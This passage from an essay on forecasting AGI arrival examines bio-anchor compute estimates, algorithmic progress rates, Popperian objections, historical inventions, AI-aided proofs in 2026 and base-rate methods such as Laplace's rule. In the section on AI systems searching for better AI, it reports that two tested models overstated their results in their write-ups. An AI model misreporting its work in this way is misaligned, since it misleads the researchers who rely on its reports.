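Crox's review, *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, gives slightly different rates, about 2.5 assumed and 12 measured, which imply waits of 30 and 11 years. The two accounts give nearly the same measured rate and differ mostly on what forecasters had assumed.

### What a gain from algorithms measures

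Even the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the method used. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines estimates of models' capabilities with their training computation and release dates. For models with the best algorithms of their time, it puts progress at a factor of about 9 per year, with estimates ranging from 3 to 40. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) breaks progress down into individual innovations and arrives at a factor of only about 2.1 per year.

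If physical computation grows 4.1 times a year, the rate used in *On the Origin*, the twelve orders of magnitude take anywhere from 5 to 13 years:

| Gain from algorithms per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to close twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 8.6 | 13 |
| 3 | 12 | 11 |
| 9 | 37 | 8 |
| 40 | 164 | 5 |

Multiplying the two rates also assumes that they are independent, which may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that algorithms became 3,360 times as efficient over about eleven years, but that a factor of 1,309 came from changes whose benefit depends on the size of the training run, leaving a factor of only about 2.6 from everything else. Much of what looks like steady discovery of better algorithms may therefore result from building bigger computers, and it would slow if computers stopped growing.

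Growth in physical computation could slow fairly soon. Crox expected it to keep its pace only until around 2030, when the leading companies would each have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for training, and about as much again to serve customers. A forecast that assumes slower hardware growth after 2030 but keeps algorithms improving at the old rate may still be too optimistic.

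The paper also finds that the measured rate of progress depends on which older algorithm serves as the baseline, and can range from zero to seemingly unlimited. "Effective compute" is a convenient unit, but no single rate for converting algorithmic improvements into computing operations holds at every scale.

### Whether a brain is any guide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, rejects the whole comparison with biology in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will need 20 watts or will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with that much power, because brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. Yudkowsky argues that they also use computation in completely different ways, and that people find the comparison of computation more convincing only because they know so little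 about how a brain or a future AGI would turn computation into thought.

On this view, the date of AGI depends on how much hardware is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware they need at each level of knowledge. Only the amount of available hardware has been charted reliably. In 1988 Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second, and predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed, and that strong AI would arrive, by about 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but this did not lead to strong AI.

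Cotra's model includes growing knowledge as a steady fall in the computation required. Yudkowsky argued from past systems that if this requirement halves every two or three years, researchers using only techniques from 2017 should have been able to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with about twice its computation. With techniques from 2006, they should have been able to play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times as much computation as DeepMind's AlphaGo used. He found both implausible because he thought the important ideas made new things possible instead of slightly reducing the computation old methods needed. The finding that gains depend on scale somewhat supports this objection, because an old method can fall further behind as the task gets harder.

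Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the foundation where Cotra worked, replied in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that he used the report to limit the range of plausible dates, and that it was never meant to find the exact requirement. Yudkowsky's own argument supports this use. If knowledge only accumulates, later methods should need less computing power than the ones Cotra imagined, so the estimated requirement is more likely to be too high than too low and can serve as a soft upper limit.

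Yudkowsky replied that a method provides an upper limit only if it works. In 2021 he suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would level off not far above GPT-3, at about the level people then expected from GPT-4. Alexander thinks later events support Cotra on this point. By early 2026 the scaling laws had mostly held, and no new paradigm had replaced neural networks trained on huge amounts of data.

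*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* disagrees, noting that GPT-5 used perhaps 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in training, about two and a half times as much as GPT-4. Each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Much of the improvement came from letting models reason longer when answering a question, and Cotra's model didn't count that computation. One reader replied that this gain is limited, because long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person.

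Steady progress is evidence against an early plateau, since it would have been unlikely if the design had stopped improving just above GPT-3. But it is weak evidence for any particular computing requirement. Models would have improved in much the same way between 2020 and 2026 whether AGI needed 10³⁰ FLOP or 10⁴⁰, so the likelihood ratio between those two figures is close to 1.

*Contra Alexander* also questions averaging several rough estimates. If an answer is the product of five guesses and each is wrong by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically wrong by a factor of about 4.6, which is often good enough. But if one guess has no connection to reality, neither does the product, and spreading the weight over six anchors helps only if at least one of them measures the right kind of thing.

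### Which inputs decide the date

Alexander summarises a different objection, from the blogger nostalgebraist, that the report runs to well over a hundred pages but its result depends on one or two inputs, some of which are guesses. Nostalgebraist thought the decisive input was the assumption that computation would keep getting cheaper, and mentioned the forecast for algorithms almost in passing. Alexander concludes that the objection was broadly right, although the forecast for algorithms turned out to matter more than the assumption about computation.

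Barnett had made a similar point before working on the Direct Approach. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra's estimate of the computation required ranges from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP, but the model uses single numbers for the price of computation, the gains from algorithms and the growth of spending. Accounting for uncertainty in those inputs would make the range of dates much wider. Before 2020, Barnett had believed that AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and the report didn't change that view much.

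Barnett also expected hardware to improve more slowly, and therefore a later date. Marius Hobbhahn changed the inputs in the other direction in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* and got a median of 2036, with a 10% chance by 2025. He correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed. The same model can therefore give 2036 or 2052, depending on rates that nobody had measured well at the time.

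Better measurements of those rates have since removed part of this uncertainty, but only part. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model for Open Philanthropy, which adds the effect of AI speeding up AI research. Its threshold is AI that could readily perform every task in the economy. Davidson guessed that getting there from AI that could perform 20% of tasks would take four more orders of magnitude of effective compute. The model originally gave a date of about 2040. Crox updated it in two ways:

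| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Measured growth in computation and algorithms | late 2034 |
| New estimate of how much AI could already automate | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox's date is about 2030, averaged over scenarios that range from 2026 to 2035. The corrected growth rates, to which Alexander attributes the change from Davidson's date, bring the date forward by only five or six years on their own. Crox's assumption that AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research has a larger effect, because it lowers the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² effective FLOP. Crox says that the percentage is "hard to ground empirically" and considers anything from 1% to 10% reasonable.

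*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* puts experienced forecasters' predictions from a tournament into Cotra's model. It warns that these forecasters would probably have rejected some of the model's assumptions, especially its distribution for how much computation is needed. Sarma and colleagues find "genuine predictive signal" in trends in computing power and investment, but they want independent researchers to test the core assumptions of the models built on those trends.

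Low estimates of the requirement can be tested once training runs reach them. Crox put the leading systems of late 2024 at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP. With growth of 12 times a year, the largest runs would have passed the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸ by the end of 2025. Cotra's rough test for a transformative model was that it would speed up the growth of the world economy tenfold, from about 3% a year to about 30%. Growth has not sped up like that, so the lower half of the lifetime anchor's range now looks improbable. It isn't excluded, because Cotra allowed researchers a few years of trying once they had the computation. The same test can eventually be applied to the short-horizon anchor at 10³¹ FLOP, but a failure there would fit equally well with a requirement of 10³⁴ FLOP and with a missing idea that no amount of computation would replace.

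## Whether the date of a missing discovery can be predicted

If scaling up present AI designs will never produce AGI because they lack an idea that nobody has had yet, then nobody can predict its date from trends in computing power alone. Many sceptics go further and hold that nobody can forecast a discovery at all. The best-known argument for this comes from the philosopher Karl Popper.

### Predicting knowledge before anyone has it

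In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argued against thinkers who believed they had found laws of history. He reasoned that no scientific method can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge changes that course and no scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow. Knowledge is unpredictable in this way, he argued, because anyone who could state today what people will discover tomorrow would have discovered it today.

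Alasdair MacIntyre, another philosopher, illustrated this in *After Virtue* (1981) with a Stone Age forecaster who predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. When a listener asks what a wheel is, the forecaster describes the rim, the hub and the spokes. The forecaster has invented the wheel by describing it, so nobody can invent it afterwards.

The physicist David Deutsch builds on Popper in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He uses "prediction" only for conclusions that follow from a good explanation, and calls any claim to know what nobody can yet know "prophecy". In Russian roulette, nobody knows whether the next shot will be fatal, but a player can work out the probability that it will be from the number of chambers. Deutsch thinks nobody can list the possible futures of a civilisation, let alone give their probabilities, because they depend on ideas that don't exist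 yet.

Deutsch's essay *Creative Blocks* (2012) applies this outlook to AGI, arguing that researchers lack a theory of how minds create new explanations and that faster computers won't provide one. But Deutsch accepts that a single idea might be all that is missing, so the argument doesn't imply a minimum time to reach AGI.

### A date without a description

MacIntyre's forecaster reveals the discovery by describing the wheel, not by saying it will come within ten years. The forecaster could have predicted that within ten years someone would find a way for one person to move a load that then took four. That prediction specifies what the discovery will do without hinting at how. Definitions of AGI also specify what a system must do, but not how to build it. Similarly, mathematicians have known for 167 years exactly what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers,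 would have to establish.

Popper's argument therefore rules out describing a missing idea in advance, but not forecasting when someone will have it. Deutsch's claim about probabilities doesn't apply to dates either, because forecasters can list the years in which AGI might arrive and ask which of them the evidence favours, even though they can't list the ideas that might lead to it.

Forecasters have even predicted the pace of progress that depended on inventions not yet made. In 1975 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, forecast that the number of components on a chip would double about every two years. It did so for roughly four decades, although engineers had yet to invent most of the techniques this required when he made the forecast. Deutsch would object that a trend is no guide without an explanation of what drives it. This trend had at least a partial explanation, since a large industry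 planned its spending around the forecast.

Progress under Moore's law is easier to predict than the arrival of a single missing idea because it averages over many inventions. If discoveries arrive at random at a steady rate, the time until the hundredth typically differs from its average by about 10%, and the time until the first by about 100%. Even someone who knew the rate exactly could give only a wide range for when one idea will arrive.

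### What past inventions show

In *Against AGI Timelines* (2023), Ben Landau-Taylor accepts that AGI is possible but argues from the history of technology that nobody can predict when such technologies will arrive. Leonardo da Vinci sketched something like a helicopter about four hundred years before one flew. Engineers who speculated about spaceflight described some machines that people later built, but also many that remain unbuilt. Landau-Taylor thinks people who expect AGI soon often do so only because they can't think of any obstacles, and finds the arguments for a long wait equally weak.

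People can sometimes work out in advance that an invention is possible, or rule out some of the dates when it could arrive. Epoch AI points to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who argued in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a German V-2 reached space. His calculation established that rockets could do it, but not when they would. Leonardo's helicopter needed an engine far lighter for its power than any that existed before about 1900. Someone who followed the progress of engines could have ruled out most of the four centuries after he drew it.

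Powered flight also shows the limits of tracking engine power. In 1894 Hiram Maxim's steam-powered machine, with two engines of 180 horsepower each, briefly lifted off its track. The Wright brothers flew nine years later on about 12 horsepower. Maxim had more than enough power but no good way to control the machine in the air. The Wrights solved that problem, and in late 1901 they tested some 200 wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel after finding that the published figures for lift were wrong.

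Wilbur Wright later admitted telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. In October 1903, ten weeks before their first powered flight, the *New York Times* suggested that a flying machine might take one to ten million years. Yet there were signs that flight was close. Otto Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides in the 1890s, and in 1896 Samuel Langley's unmanned steam-powered model flew about a kilometre. Neither result showed when people would fly, but both were more likely if flight was near than if it was a century away.

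Forecasts about nuclear energy changed as physicists learned more. By 1920 they could estimate from the masses of atoms how much energy nuclei held. But in September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the nucleus, told a meeting that anyone who looked to the nucleus for power was talking moonshine. Soon after reading a report of the speech, Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction, in which each neutron that hits a nucleus releases more neutrons to hit others.

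Szilard had the central idea but didn't know which element would work, and spent five years failing to find it. In December 1938 he told the British Admiralty, which was keeping his patent secret, that there was no longer any point in maintaining it. That same month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, found evidence that neutrons split uranium. Even then Enrico Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%, but his reactor produced one in December 1942. The wait could have been almost any length until the discovery about uranium, after which most of the remaining work was measurement and engineering.

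Predictions about fusion power were wrong in the other direction, because they were too early. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. Physicists already had the basic idea, and in the same year John Lawson worked out how hot and dense a fuel must be, and for how long, to yield more energy than it takes in. Fusion researchers therefore had a target and a way to measure how far they were from it, which AGI researchers don't have.

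The people who predicted when fusion power would arrive were still wrong by decades. Hot fuel was unstable in ways they hadn't foreseen, and governments spent less than the plans required. It took until December 2022 for an experiment in California to get more energy from fusion (3.15 million joules) than its lasers delivered to the fuel (2.05 million). The lasers drew about 300 million joules from the grid.

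Landau-Taylor is right that this history offers no method for naming a year. Experts' dates were too late for flight and nuclear energy and too early for fusion. However, three famous cases can't establish how large such errors usually are, and anyone can pick a case with a long wait or a short one. The errors also count against confident dates much more than against a probability distribution that covers many decades.

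### A simple core or a chain of insights

Some researchers who think an idea is missing still estimate when it will be found. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes argues that large language models will never become AGI. He thinks they lack a fairly simple core of intelligence, and expects someone to find it in roughly 5 to 25 years.

The evidence for a simple core comes from the brain. The human cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, each with around six layers, and Byrnes regards it as more or less one learning algorithm repeated throughout. Its design has to fit in the small human genome, and that design changed little between our ape ancestors and us. Yet humans invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to it. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers do, but none has led to a simulation that can do what the cortex does, so Byrnes concludes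 that a powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

Byrnes expects that once the new kind of AI does anything that looks relevant to AGI, another 0 to 30 person-years of research will take it to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. He thinks this would take two years at most. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, puts the same gap at millions of person-years.

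If Byrnes is right, the steady improvement of language models is almost no evidence about when AGI will arrive, and the new design might look unimpressive until shortly before AGI arrives. But even if the cortex runs a simple algorithm, that doesn't limit how long people will take to find it. Readers of the essay disagreed about whether language models are near a limit. Several rival network designs perform about as well as the standard one. One reader took this as a sign that most gains now come from scale, and another replied that all of these designs might share a limit, but the observation fits both explanations.

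Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* that AGI within ten years is not extremely likely. In an earlier essay, Benson-Tilsen described AGI as the product of a set of significant ideas about intelligence, comparable to the idea of probability or of a universal computer. Many of these ideas depend on earlier ones, so researchers can't find them all at once, and adding more researchers barely speeds up their discovery. Benson-Tilsen put the chance of AGI in the next ten to fifteen years at 3–10%, with a median around 2075, but acknowledged that these numbers were little better than guesses.

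Benson-Tilsen suggested modelling the wait with Erlang distributions, which describe how long a given number of random events takes when each can begin only after the last. If ideas arrive at a rate of r per year, the chance of having all k of them within t years is

P = 1 − e^(−rt) × (1 + rt + (rt)²/2! + … + (rt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

The table assumes, purely for illustration, that each idea takes ten years on average.

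| Ideas still missing | Chance within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 86% | 95% |
| 2 | 26% | 59% | 80% |
| 3 | 8% | 32% | 58% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 5% | 18% |

A forecaster who doesn't know how many ideas are missing can average over the rows. With equal weight on each row, the chance of finding all the missing ideas is 25% within ten years and 46% within twenty. A forecast is still possible without knowing the number, but it is more spread out. The weights and the ten-year average are made up for this example, and nobody has measured either for AGI.

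### Whether ideas follow computation

In a 2023 interview, Carl Shulman gave the main reason for expecting the missing ideas soon. The computation used in AI was growing about four times as fast as it had for most of the field's history, so researchers were moving quickly through the range of amounts that AGI might need. Shulman argued that the chance of AGI in any given year is unusually high while such rapid growth lasts.

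Predicting a discovery's date from the falling price of computing works best if ideas are easy to come by and hard to test. In image recognition, for example, researchers had trained convolutional networks by 1989, but these networks only clearly beat their rivals in 2012, when graphics chips made it practical to train large ones. If other good ideas also lack only computing power, cheaper computing will reveal them.

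A reader who replied to Byrnes estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in a lifetime, and that a training run of that size cost around $200,000 and would cost perhaps $30,000 five years later. A billion dollars would then buy about 33,000 runs instead of 5,000. Even so, the reader didn't think that cheap computation alone should raise the chance of AGI within ten years above about 25%.

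Benson-Tilsen objects that the argument holds only if every necessary input is growing. Computation grows several-fold a year, but the number of people doing deep original work on the nature of intelligence doesn't, and many newcomers to AI spend their time scaling up or adjusting existing ideas. Maxim's machine, for example, had all the power it needed in 1894, but the missing ideas took another nine years.

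In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander asks how different the missing idea would have to be from current methods. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, thinks AGI may come from deep learning but not from language models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks deep learning will have to be combined with something else. In either case, researchers would keep much of what they already have. Alexander also applies Lindy's law to the gaps between such advances. Under this rule, a process is expected to continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

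Alexander's argument is stronger on what would happen after the discovery. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, the network design it uses, and companies spent most of that time scaling up. They could now give a new design enormous computing power almost at once. Alexander adds that if language models stopped improving, the companies would try other proposals they already have. That would be quick if one of those proposals were right, but Alexander gives no evidence that one is. The argument therefore supports a shorter estimate of the time from discovery to AGI, but the time until the discovery remains uncertain.

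### How long mathematical problems stay open

Mathematics has better records of searches for ideas than most fields, because people write conjectures down and it is usually clear when someone has settled one. The research group AI Impacts collected the dates of well-known conjectures and found that the time to a solution roughly followed an exponential distribution with a half-life of about 100 years. The group warned of selection bias, since a conjecture may become famous because it resists proof.

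With that half-life, an open problem has about a 0.7% chance of being solved each year, however old it is. The Riemann hypothesis would therefore have about a 7% chance of being solved over any ten years. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that every input that makes the zeta function zero, apart from some trivial ones, has a real part of exactly ½. The zeta function controls how the prime numbers are distributed. In February 2026, *The Riemann Hypothesis* described the hypothesis as perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

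Byrnes had used it as an example of why a simple idea might stay undiscovered. A proof would have earned a million-dollar prize and lasting fame, but nobody had found one. Byrnes wasn't sure that anyone would have, even if companies had spent billions of dollars on it.

In August 2026 Anthropic asked a research version of Claude to try to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic reported that Claude could not do so but found a related result. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros of the zeta function are where Riemann expected, and Claude raised this to 67.2%. It tried 650 ideas that failed. In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said there was "no pathway" from these approaches to the hypothesis. The magazine said the problem was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier.

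On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. The proof doesn't contradict Maynard's remark, which was about particular approaches and gave no date. But it came within about three months of the remark, so anyone who had inferred from the remark that a proof was far off would have been wrong.

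Other old problems were solved at nearly the same time. The exponent of matrix multiplication measures how quickly the work of multiplying two tables of numbers grows with their size. Between 1990 and 2024, researchers lowered the best known value from about 2.3755 to 2.3713. At that pace, reaching 2.25 would have taken roughly another thousand years. OpenAI published a method that reached it in October 2026, and in November released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better, as Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Many researchers had expected the final answer to be 2, so they had misjudged both the answer and how long it would take to find.

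OpenAI also released AI solutions to what Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), calls the two big open problems in optimisation. The first solution is a method for linear programming, which means finding the best plan under linear constraints, whose number of steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. The second disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns the length of paths along the edges of many-dimensional shapes. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September.

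That makes five major problems in about three months. At the old rate, one problem on a list of 100 would be solved about every year and a half, and the chance of five being solved in three months would be about one in a million. Even with 1,000 problems on the list, the chance would be only about 3%. It is far more likely that the rate had risen because AI had begun working on the problems. How long the problems had been open reflected how hard they were for human mathematicians, so it was a poor guide to how much longer they would stay open.

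These results partly support the sceptic, since neither the age of a problem nor the recent pace of work on it gave a useful estimate of when it would be solved. They also undermine the common argument that the wait will be long because clever people have already looked for the missing idea for decades.

### How much of the work AI did

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis took a lot of human help. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports, citing Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine*, that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Kakaes that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. Mathematicians had therefore been producing the material for a proof all along, though nobody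 could see that a proof was getting closer.

This bears on Benson-Tilsen's view that language models mostly recombine ideas from their training data. Benson-Tilsen said that evidence against this view could be an AI that came up with many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians, or one that did insightful science on its own. Maynard said the problem had needed "a new real idea", which Claude's August result seemed to provide. One idea is fewer than the many Benson-Tilsen described, but it is some evidence that language models can produce new ideas.

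Mathematicians know that the November proof is correct, but they will need longer to judge its ideas and are still working out why it succeeds. Alpöge's written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres. By 22 November, Rubinstein (2026) had drafted a 265-page guide with the help of AI, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but does not prove any of them outright.

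### AI systems searching for better AI

If the missing idea is about AI, it matters more whether AI systems can make discoveries in their own field. Epoch AI tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

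Two newer models did better, though they didn't fully solve the task. They already knew of the method, so their scores are weak evidence of their ability to discover it. Any test of this kind has the same problem, because each new generation of models learns from more recent papers. The testers have to keep finding human discoveries that are worth rediscovering and too recent for the models to have read about.

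Kirgis and colleagues avoided this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) by using unpublished work. They took the central research questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference, and gave each question to AI agents, which can run code and experiments on their own. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the research questions, and the researchers rejected both of the agents' papers.

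In another 2026 test, Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, cut agents off from the internet in case existing solutions had been distracting them. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and the best results used techniques similar to published ones. But the models differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how well they interpreted noisy results. These differences suggest that research ability is still improving from one model to the next.

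These tests are evidence that in mid-2026 AI was not yet greatly speeding up the search for major new ideas about AI. The evidence is limited, because few human researchers would produce a fundamentally new method in six days either, and Kirgis and colleagues had only two cases. Companies also report that AI does much of their routine research. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that Claude could handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts. That claim does not cover the paradigm shifts themselves, which are what matter if AGI needs a missing idea.

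### Which kind of search AGI requires

One explanation for the contrast is that a program can tell for certain whether each step of a mathematical proof follows, however strange the argument. Rubinstein's computers compiled all 175,187 files of the Riemann proof and checked them with two independent programs within a day of its release. An AI can therefore make thousands of attempts and discard the failures without a person checking them. In open-ended research, people have to judge whether a question is worth asking and whether the answer is any good.

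This explains the result of Kirgis and colleagues better than it explains Epoch AI's. Training methods can also be scored by how much they improve a model, and the models in Epoch AI's test still recovered only a small part of the gain. But each measurement in AI research takes a training run, which costs money and gives a noisy result. Results from small runs may also mislead, because some methods help only at a large scale.

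In AGI research, improvements to existing designs can largely be checked, and AI can already do much of that work. Recognising a missing idea may be much harder. If Byrnes is right, the new kind of AI will do worse than language models at almost everything until late in its development, so a search that keeps whatever scores best would discard it. The final test for AGI is also slow and expensive, and people still disagree about what would pass.

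The date could depend heavily on how much AI speeds up this less checkable part of the search. In the illustration with three missing ideas and ten years for each, tripling the rate of discovery would raise the chance of finding them all within a decade from 8% to 58%. The results in mathematics make a speed-up of that size more plausible, but the tests on AI research show no sign that it had begun by October 2026. If a model recovered most of the gain from a training method it had never seen, that would be much stronger evidence of such a speed-up than another famous proof.

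## Estimating from base rates when the mechanism is unknown

A forecaster who doesn't know how AGI would work, or which idea is missing, still knows how long people have been trying to build it. The field of AI began with a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by 2026 they had been trying for 70 years. Several statistical rules convert such a length of time into a probability. The sceptic's fourth premise is that these rules are no guide to AGI in particular.

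### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, assumes that every trial independently has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely before the first trial. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* states these assumptions for coin tosses.

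For AGI, let each year of research be a trial. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and averaging this over all values of p gives 1/(n + 1). After n failures, the chance of m more is therefore

1/(n + m + 1) ÷ 1/(n + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

and the chance of success is whatever remains:

P(success within m more years) = m/(n + m + 1)

After 70 years without AGI, the chance of achieving it in the next ten is 10/81, or about 12%. The cumulative chance reaches 50% after another 71 years, in 2097.

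The answer depends on when the count begins. Tom Davidson discusses several starting dates in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. The table applies Laplace's rule to each.

| Start of the search | Reason for starting there | Chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Computing power comparable to a brain became affordable | 27% |
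| 1956 | AI became a research field | 12% |
| 1945 | First digital computer | 11% |
| 1650 | Philosophers began to treat reasoning as a system of symbols | 2.6% |
| 5000 BC | People have always tried to automate their work | 0.1% |

The last row treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 counted as 139 to 220 modern years. That raises the figure in that row to between 3% and 5%.

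The unit of trial can also change the answer. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. One counts the decade as a single trial and finds a 67% chance that the next decade will also be quiet. The other counts each year as a trial and gets 52%. They disagree because each assumed a 50% chance of an earthquake in the first trial, and their trials differ in length. Sevilla and Erdil recommend a formula that gives the same answer in any unit of time. If an event has not happened for T years, the chance that it will not happen for another t years is T/(T + t). For AGI, this gives a 12.5% chance of success in ten years, almost the same as before.

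Counting effort instead of time makes a much larger difference. Suppose each researcher-year is a trial and the cumulative total grows by 11% a year. The next ten years will then contain nearly twice as many trials as all of history, and Laplace's rule gives a 65% chance of AGI. If a trial is instead a 1% increase in the total, steady growth produces the same number of trials every year and the chance goes back to about 12%. Davidson prefers the second definition because research usually has diminishing returns and the effort AGI needs is uncertain by orders of magnitude.

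A trial could also be a 1% increase in the computation used by the largest training run. Davidson estimates that this computation grew by almost 18 orders of magnitude between 1956 and 2020 and would grow by another three to six by 2036. Laplace's rule then gives a 16–26% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036, compared with 20% when each trial is a calendar year.

### Starting from a more realistic chance

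Laplace's rule is far too optimistic at the start of a search. In 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. In *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, Davidson applies it to the Gherkin, a London skyscraper finished in 2003, which would have had a 50% chance of collapsing in its first year under the rule.

Davidson's report therefore lets the forecaster choose two numbers that Laplace's rule fixes. The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the chance of success in the first trial. The number of virtual successes, v, determines how quickly failures reduce that chance. After n failures,

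P(success in the next trial) = 1/(N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. If the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 50 years pass without success, the chance for the next year falls to 1/600 when v is 0.1, 1/150 when v is 1, and 1/105 when v is 10. Davidson found the drop to 1/600 much too large and the drop to 1/105 much too small, and favoured values of v from 0.5 to 1.

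The first-trial probability has to come from reference classes. Davidson used four, with one calendar year as the trial:

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative Davidson considered it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field tries to build | Above 1/3,000, with estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | Most |
| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
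| High-impact technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or more strictly 1/300 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the first class, Davidson listed 11 past achievements, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out fields that failed, the more cautious estimate assumes only a 25% chance of success within 100 years, which corresponds to 1/300. The second class rests on only two past events. The third is a check on the method. If researchers are pursuing ten such technologies and nobody expects any of them within a decade, the method should not predict several in that time.

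Mathematical conjectures have the best data but resemble AGI least. In *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs*, Sempere (2023) recorded when each of 206 conjectures was posed and planned to check a few years later whether the rule had correctly predicted how many would be solved. AI has since begun solving old problems at a much higher rate, so the test will now partly measure AI's effect on mathematics. This also makes the estimate of 1/170 less reliable.

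Davidson settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the central value, and called all the arguments for it "fairly weak". This is the hardest of the inputs to constrain, and it also matters most. With v equal to 1, the chance of success within m more trials is m/(N + n + m − 1), which gives:

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, as of 2020 | AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
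| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 8% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 6% |
| 1/300 | 4% | 3% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/3,000 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The other choices matter less once the first-trial probability is low. At 1/300, starting in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the 2020 figure from 4.2% to 4.8%, and halving v lowers it to 3.6%. The unit of trial still has a large effect, because AI's inputs have grown unusually fast. Davidson's central estimate was 4% when trials were measured in calendar years, 8% in researcher-years and 15% in computation.

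Davidson combined these versions, along with a 10% initial probability that AGI is impossible, and got an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Other inputs that seemed plausible gave results from 1% to 18%. The central estimate for AGI by 2100 was 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%.

If AGI had not arrived by 2025, the central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. The framework counts the years up to 2025 only as more years of failure, even though AI went from GPT-3 to systems that could help prove famous theorems in that time. Davidson deliberately left out all evidence about how close AI systems are to AGI, and presented the result as a starting point to which others would add that evidence.

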